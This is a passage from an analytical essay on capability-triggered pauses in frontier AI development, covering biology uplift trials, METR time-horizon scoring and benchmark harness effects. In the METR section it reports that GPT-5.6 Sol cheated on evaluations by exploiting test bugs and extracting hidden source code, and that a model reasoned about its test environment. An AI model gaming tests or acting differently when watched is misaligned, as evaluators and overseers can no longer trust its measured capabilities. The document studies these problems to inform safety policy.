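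The case gives some support to people who would slow down without waiting for a test result. It suggests that development can pass a threshold, at least on one reading, and continue because nobody had agreed what would count as passing it. The case doesn't show that a halt would have been right. The institute's finding also describes the models of 2025, and their successors are considerably more capable.

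### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei rejects a halt but wants more time than his company would take by slowing down only after a bad test result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

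Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, says more about what slowing down would involve. He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. He therefore gives no risk estimate, and someone who disagreed with him about the danger could still accept his plan if they thought the extra time would help. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes careful work can make the risks very small, or how he would find out if it could not. This matters because Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that it cannot.

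Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident, unlike OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year. Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei expects these to make up for part of the delay, but by no means all.

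WPXI reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. He has made larger sacrifices with less publicity. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, he wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

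### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may still use it for security and safety work if they have found it safe to use internally. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

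He would like the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for every frontier company whenever a model is much more capable than the last. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Business Standard points out that there is no common method for determining whether a model can safely help to train its successor. The wait would give people time to study a new model while no such test exists.

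A fixed wait slows a fast process much more than a slow one. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year if each generation depended entirely on help from the one before and that work stopped during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
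| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If each generation takes 120 days, the 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by about a tenth. If each takes five days, the 14-day wait reduces the number by about three quarters, and the 90-day wait reduces it by about 95%. The 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however fast the models became at research. The speed limit therefore becomes stricter in the situation Amodei fears most, without anyone having to detect it.

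The table exaggerates the effect at today's speeds, because engineers can keep using the previous model during the wait. A developer could also make each generation a larger improvement on the last, or use the new model on projects the developer classifies as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research.

### What a fixed delay leaves undecided

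Supporters of triggers can reply that an immediate halt requires agreement on risk, which doesn't exist. Developer B refused an immediate halt in the earlier example, and the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed widely after eight weeks of argument. People who want an immediate halt have to persuade the sceptics or defeat them politically, whereas supporters of a trigger only need sceptics to say what would change their minds.

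Shifting the burden of proof runs into the same disagreement. Suppose a developer may continue once the probability of a dangerous capability is below 1%. After a single failed test of the kind described above, the sceptical developer who began at 2% would be at 0.2% and consider the matter proved, while the worried developer would still be at 4%. To get the same decision from both, the rule would have to specify which tests a model must fail, and the two developers would again have to negotiate over tests.

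A short delay is easier to accept, but B, the sceptic, still limits its length. Suppose that B's 1-unit halt lasts a year, that the loss from a delay is proportional to its length, and that the safety work done during a delay removes a tenth of the danger. Counting only the risk after a warning, as before, developer A would agree to a delay of up to 31 weeks and B to about one week. B would accept six weeks only if the safety work done in that time removed more than about 58% of the danger. The trigger appealed to B because B expected never to have to halt, and a delay that starts on a fixed date lacks that appeal.

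A fixed delay should be easy to verify, since a calendar needs less interpretation than a test. This is truer of model releases, which are public, than of pre-training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. It also reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented one as a safety measure. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, the blog accepts that some date moved, but it objects that only Anthropic can supply the dates. Outside evaluators working inside the company might fill that gap. Anthropic had conceded the general point in June. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company says that a joint pause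 would require the leading laboratories to take part and to have a credible way of showing that they had slowed.

The larger drawback is that a fixed delay is set without knowing what the evidence will show. Six weeks may be far too long if the new safeguards are ready in three, or far too short if researchers discover something alarming in the fifth. Amodei allows for the second possibility, saying he would delay again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition makes the delay responsive to evidence, but it doesn't specify which observations would satisfy the company, so an outsider who could verify every date still couldn't tell in January whether Anthropic had kept to its own standard.

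Besides its time-based rules, Amodei's legislative plan would require risk assessments when a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model, and would let the authorities block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a related idea of his, a checkpoint where the developer of a model that reached a defined threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. The developer would bear the burden of proof only after a test showed that the model had reached the threshold, so a sceptic who expected that never to happen could still agree to the rule. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's essay leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values for them.

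## Whether biology tests give a clear answer

A pause triggered by test results works only if the tests can show what a model can do. Biology is a good field for checking whether they can, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had models near their biology thresholds in 2025, and researchers have since published a large laboratory trial with human participants.

### From question sets to laboratory trials

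The cheapest biology tests are question sets, which a developer can run on every new model and compare with experts' scores. In longer tasks, the model uses software tools to work through a design problem in several steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model. In a planning trial, some volunteers can use the model and others only the internet, and graders score the plans they write. A laboratory trial compares two such groups doing lab work, which takes manual skill as well as knowledge.

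A model's failure on a question set can rule out a danger, as in Karnofsky's example of textbook questions about pathogens, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information such questions cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm. A model that has this information may still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of practical work.

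Suppose every model with the dangerous capability passes a certain question set, so a fail rules the capability out. A pass raises the worried developer's estimate that a model has the capability from 30% to 81% if one in ten harmless models also passes, but only to 32% if nine in ten do. As models in general learn more biology, more harmless models pass the same question set, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of the capability.

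Some test sets had moved far in that direction by mid-2025. On one virology test, even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without extra safeguards, scored above the average expert. OpenAI found that every model it compared on a similar set, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI had established

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at preventing sophisticated non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, and filters that block help with weapons. In the system card, its published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic wrote that it "could not conclusively rule out" ASL-3 capabilities, but was confident that the model fell short of the next level, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. In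 its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections and might remove them if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

The card gives the lines that Anthropic used for its main tests, which makes it possible to compare them with the results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
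| Two long virology tasks | Rules the capability out below 50%, rules it in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The average expert's score, 22.1% | Above the line, as was the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

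If Anthropic had promised to halt on one of these results, the choice of test would have decided whether it stopped. The planning trial's result was on the acceptable side of its threshold. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, who scored 63% on average with the model and 25% without it, give or take 13 points. If those 13 points describe the spread among participants, the uplift could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 times. Anthropic considered the measured uplift of 2.53 times too close to the threshold to rule the capability out. It also did not treat the 83% on one virology task as confirming the capability, partly because the model made serious errors elsewhere. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical mistake.

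Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule was to test further. The model's uplift in the planning trial was only 1.7 times, and red-teamers found it clearly weaker than Opus 4, so Anthropic kept it under the ordinary protections. Anthropic's decisions on the two models were reasonable, but neither follows from the score thresholds alone.

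OpenAI was in a similar position in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates software. It treated the model as High in biology, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the same, and a colleague said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

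ChatGPT agent had not improved much on most of OpenAI's tests. It did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but still below the median expert. It did much better on ten hard questions that required searching the literature, answering four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts tried the model for three to five hours each. They thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience, and that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment. Some of its errors could have set back even a partly experienced person by months.

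OpenAI said it acted because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and several small improvements could together take a model across. This reasoning addresses a real problem, since a developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last will never act on a long series of small steps. But it also means that no single result changed the classification, so an outsider could not have predicted the change from the scores. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence when it released GPT-5 in August.

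Neither company halted development. Each released its model with safeguards, a much smaller cost than the one a pause trigger would impose.

### Three thresholds and three readings

Google DeepMind had the same doubt that summer but resolved it the other way. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) appeared on 1 August. The company at first could not rule out that this model had reached its biology threshold, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. When it revised its framework in September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats.

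Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, did not reach the alert threshold in the revised framework. This threshold is meant to show when a model may be getting close to a higher one. Deep Think had reached the earlier version of the alert threshold, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on one collection of laboratory questions, and their virology scores were not significantly different. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold because Google DeepMind had changed how it measured danger. The company says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

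The three companies' thresholds sound alike, but they differ on whom the model must help and what must follow from the help.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds | A novice | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help counts | "Significantly" | "Meaningfully" | Uplift in scenarios the company has chosen |
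| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Severe biological harm | Additional expected harm at a severe scale |
| Finding in 2025 | Not ruled out for Claude Opus 4 | No definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent, but treated as High | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern what somebody could do with the model. Google DeepMind's concerns expected harm, so it also depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. That makes it closer to the risk thresholds that Campos wanted and brings in the same disagreements. Google DeepMind concedes that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain and makes the final decision through a "holistic, expert-led" judgment.

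The companies also measure help against different baselines. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 with the tools available in 2023, while Google DeepMind's red-teamers compared Gemini 3 Pro with what people could find on the web. A developer that adopted all three thresholds could therefore get different answers about the same model even if it applied each threshold correctly.

### The novice trial

The laboratory trial was meant to reduce this dependence on indirect evidence. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. Luca Righetti, who built the epidemic model described earlier, was a senior author of the paper.

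The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

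The tasks simulated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without them. This difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with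 models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. If the estimate follows a roughly log-normal curve, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate on such a task. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

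Both groups did far worse than the researchers had planned for. The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would finish the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI would have needed 13 successes, about two and a half times the other group's rate, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

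### How a sceptic and a worrier can each cite the trial

A sceptic can say that researchers finally ran the right kind of experiment and the predicted danger did not appear. No more novices succeeded with two months of access to the best models, without safety filters, than with the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In the cell culture task, people who used the models more did no better than people who used them less, and the group became less confident over the weeks that the models were helping. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

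A worried developer can answer that the trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the models double a novice's odds of success, and otherwise expects no effect, a non-significant result should lower that estimate only to about 22%, because the trial would have missed a doubling nearly two times in three. The actual counts would lower it to roughly 15%, because the group with models did slightly worse. The developer can also cite the progress on 21 of the 22 steps and ask what would have happened with more time. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of those with models never gave them an image to examine.

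A second study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), is more alarming. It reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. The 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, just above the laboratory study's interval, which ends at 2.62. The results don't contradict each other, because this study measured accuracy on written work and the other measured success in laboratory work. They fit the explanation that models help a lot with knowledge and much less with manual work. How worrying this is depends on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon is manual, and the experts Anthropic consulted disagreed about that.

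Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Someone worried about the risk will take this to mean that novices could still learn to get more out of the same models. A sceptic will reply that the novices' failure to do so is part of what the threshold is meant to cover.

The estimate of 1.42 could also count differently under different developers' thresholds. Whether it is "significant" or "meaningful" help depends on how those words are defined. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of harm, which can be calculated from Righetti's figures if the same factor applied to the share of graduates able to make a virus. That share would rise from about 1% to 1.4%, adding about 500 expected deaths a year. At the top of the interval, the increase would be about 1,900 expected deaths a year. Somebody would still have to decide whether either number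 is harm "at severe scale".

### Why the answer came late

The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the sessions ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By the time of publication, Google DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

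Much of this delay arises because people need weeks to learn laboratory work, however quickly a model answers. The trial's value also depends on registering the analysis in advance, hiding from the assessors which group each participant was in, and checking the results carefully. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

Developers can get some of the information sooner. When Google DeepMind decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, it considered preliminary results from a novice trial by Panoplia Laboratories that had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped to fund the Active Site trial, coordinated the Panoplia trial. But a trial of an older model is weak support for a claim that a newer one is safe, because a novice who failed with the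 older model might succeed with the newer one.

### Outside criticism of the developers' tests

Some critics have questioned whether the developers' conclusions follow from their tests. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the ChatGPT Agent model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3. OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as High but not those earlier models, which suggests that either the earlier classification was too lax or the later one was based on something other than the scores. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, calls the classification a "significant step" that puts safety first. Both views can be right, because a cautious decision may be good policy even when the test results don't require it.

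The test harness can also distort a result. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, the model's behaviour appeared to change partway through. It stopped running long searches and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two of the tests fell below o3's. Anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the newer model knew less. OpenAI describes the opposite distortion, in which a model with web access finds an answer online and scores well without the ability the question was meant to measure.

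By early 2026 the complaints were about the whole process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model with ASL-3 protections but thought the company's process "is breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for the next major model.

Later in the year, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. They thought the finding was probably correct, but noted that it relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model in one automated test, so the model's score may have understated its ability. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not reported any outside check of its biology finding.

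These criticisms apply to companies that publish enough about their tests for others to criticise. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, lists more than ten biology and chemistry tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

### Where the developers stand now

Anthropic no longer describes its leading models as uncertain cases under the threshold for known weapons, which it now calls CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, outside notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that in April 2026 the company considered the threshold "likely crossed" because the model gave specific and actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. Saving experts time differs from enabling novices to succeed, which is what the laboratory trial had measured. *Section 2* of the notes adds that Anthropic's 2026 policy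 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

The doubt is now about novel weapons, which Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than its judgments about earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

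Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 shortly before. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, the earlier text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. A worried reader could argue that a model able to help well-resourced groups significantly came close to meeting the earlier description, though a sceptic could reply that the description was vague enough to cover a good search engine.

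In July, Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It has since given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic has therefore responded to the lower threshold by varying the protections on its models while continuing to release them.

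Real-world misuse is another source of evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, a 154-page Anthropic report describes several cases in which scientific researchers used the company's models to that end. If the newspaper's account is accurate, these cases show that some people will try, which no capability test can establish. They are weaker evidence about CB-1, which concerns people with only basic training, and they don't show how far the researchers would have got without the models.

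### A result that could have settled the matter

In its analysis for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic came close to supplying an agreed result when it judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62, and its estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 with an upper limit of 2.35. If Anthropic and its critics had agreed beforehand to apply the 2.8 threshold to the trial, they would have had to accept in February 2026 that the models of mid-2025 lacked the capability. Someone worried about the risk might have rejected that agreement, because uplift can multiply over the stages of a project. An uplift of 1.42 times at each of three independent stages gives a total of about 2.9, and the trial left out several stages that a real attacker would face.

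The parties would also have had to choose whether to measure the increase as a ratio or a difference. In the earlier example based on Righetti's figures, the capability threshold was a rise from about 1% to about 5% of graduates, which came to a difference of 8.2 percentage points in a trial. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the control group succeeded. A fivefold increase would have meant a success rate of 33% with AI models, and an 8.2-point increase a rate of 14.8%. A result of 20% would have met the second standard but not the first, so developers who had agreed only on the capability threshold could have disagreed about whether it had been reached.

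Suppose the developers had chosen the difference of 8.2 points as the threshold. With 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, they could catch a model at the threshold 19 times out of 20 only by halting unless the control group had more successes than the AI group. That rule would also cause a halt for more than half of all harmless models. The actual result, four successes with AI and five without, would have let development continue, but one more success in the AI group would have caused a halt. With about 260 people in each group, more than three times as many, the developers could have halted only when the AI group had at least ten more successes. This would have kept the chance of missing a model at the threshold and the chance of halting for a harmless one each below 1 in 20.

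The agreement would also need a rule for newer models, since each trial will probably finish after the next model appears. The rule could use the cheap tests. A model that failed an agreed question set could go ahead, and one that passed would need safeguards until a new trial produced results. The developers would halt only if those results exceeded the agreed threshold and the safeguards were not good enough. The sceptic would have to accept spending some money on safeguards for models that later proved harmless, and the worrier would have to accept that a model might be in use for most of a year before anyone knew how much it helped a novice.

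## Whether tests of autonomy and AI research give a clear answer

Tests of autonomy measure how much work a model can complete without help. The model does the tasks alone on a computer, so these tests avoid the delays of the Active Site trial and should suit a pause trigger better than biology trials do. But in 2026, evaluators got very different results for the same model depending on how they scored its runs and which software they ran it in.

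### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and measured how consistently it finished each one. The horizon is not the time the model spends working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A task that takes a person eight hours still counts as an eight-hour task if the model finishes it in twenty minutes.

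METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Take an invented model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 13 hours. If the model completed 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve would be so much flatter that it would reach 50% only at about 280 hours, far beyond the longest task in the set. A different verdict on one in five of the eight-hour runs would make the horizon more than 20 times as long.

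### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) struggled to get a clear answer in June because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

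METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon two other ways. The table compares the results with a hypothetical agreement to halt development at a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Halt if the estimate passes 40 hours | Halt unless the whole interval is below 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
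| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Continue | Too close to call |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Halt | Halt |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Halt | Halt |

Developers who had agreed on 40 hours but not on how to treat cheating could each have defended the answer they preferred. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting every one as a success assumes it could. Neither assumption is likely to be true of all the runs. Discarding the cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

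How to count a result that a model got by cheating depends partly on the danger the trigger is for. Copying a hidden answer is poor evidence that a model can carry out long research projects, but if developers worry that a model could escape their control, finding a way round the rules is part of the ability they are testing for.

Cheating lowers a model's score under METR's usual method. If a developer trained its model to stop cheating, the measured horizon might rise past 40 hours, and the developer would then have to halt even though the model's abilities hadn't changed. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an agreement would have to specify that wording too.

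METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR could assess the capability without a usable score. This is an advantage of naming a capability in the trigger, but it leaves the decision to somebody's judgment. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a low score is weaker grounds for letting development continue.

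### One model in two harnesses

Changing the test harness can affect a test result as much as changing the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. The benchmark gives an unusually clean comparison of harnesses, because the organisation that runs it published results for the same model in two harnesses on the same day in September 2026, although it doesn't test for a dangerous ability.

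The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* depend heavily on what information the model can retain. In the Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
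| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A pause trigger set at 80% would have stopped development at every setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the Standard harness is still large, about eightfold, but Sol could already have achieved some of the remaining gain with different harness settings. OpenAI's *How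 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had reported in July 2026 that Sol did much better when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A pause trigger needs to do both to some degree, because rivals will want equal treatment, but a test meant to catch a danger should come close to the most the model can do. One solution would be to require each developer to test with the best harness it uses in its own products or research. A developer could still delay building a better harness until after the test, so the agreement would also need to require a new test whenever the harness improved.

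The same problem has come up in a test of AI research skills. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a kernel, a small program that does calculations on a chip. The model made it 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times as fast with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 to reach a 300-fold speedup, so changing the software raised the result from slightly less than a day of expert work to more than a week.

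### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Developers watch for AI that can do AI research because it could shorten the time between models and make new ones harder for people to understand or control. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for this ability. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling", roughly how fast computing power and the efficiency of its use grow.

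A model that crossed the lower threshold needed security that Anthropic already had in place. The company also had to write an "affirmative case", in which it identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend and argued that it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels, explaining how. A model that crossed the higher threshold needed at least enough security to stop states from stealing its weights.

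Version 3 replaced the lower and higher thresholds with a single one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already defined the higher threshold this way in practice, so the change removed the lower threshold, along with the duty to write an affirmative case. Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap when a model reaches the remaining threshold.

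Automating a job and doubling the pace of progress are different achievements. If entry-level work took up 40% of the time on which progress depends, a model that did all of it instantly would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take just as long. That model would cross the old threshold, for automating a job, but not the new one, for doubling the pace of progress. A model that made 80% of everybody's work three times as fast would speed progress up about 2.1 times without replacing anyone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become massively faster even with people still choosing the direction of research.

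The newer threshold is closer to the harm but harder to measure, because it requires separating AI's effect from everything else that speeds up progress. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the research institute Epoch AI sees a faster trend since early 2024 in its index of 37 benchmarks. Much of that speedup could come from more chips and researchers. Anthropic's July description of its model Claude Opus 5 accordingly refers to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

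Two analysts who agree on the pace of progress could still disagree about whether a model has crossed that threshold. If progress were running at 2.2 times the old rate, and extra chips and staff alone would have produced 1.5 times, AI would account for a factor of about 1.5. If chips and staff would have produced only 1.1 times, AI would account for a doubling. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so analysts would have to estimate it, and a test-based trigger was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

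### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 against the older, lower threshold in February 2026. Its automated tests were meant to rule out the capability, but the model did too well on most of them for that. On a set of small research projects, for instance, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the capability, and the model scored 0.61. The model fell short on a few tests, including the harder part of a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

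Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. They judged whether better tools and supporting software had a more than 50% chance of making the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

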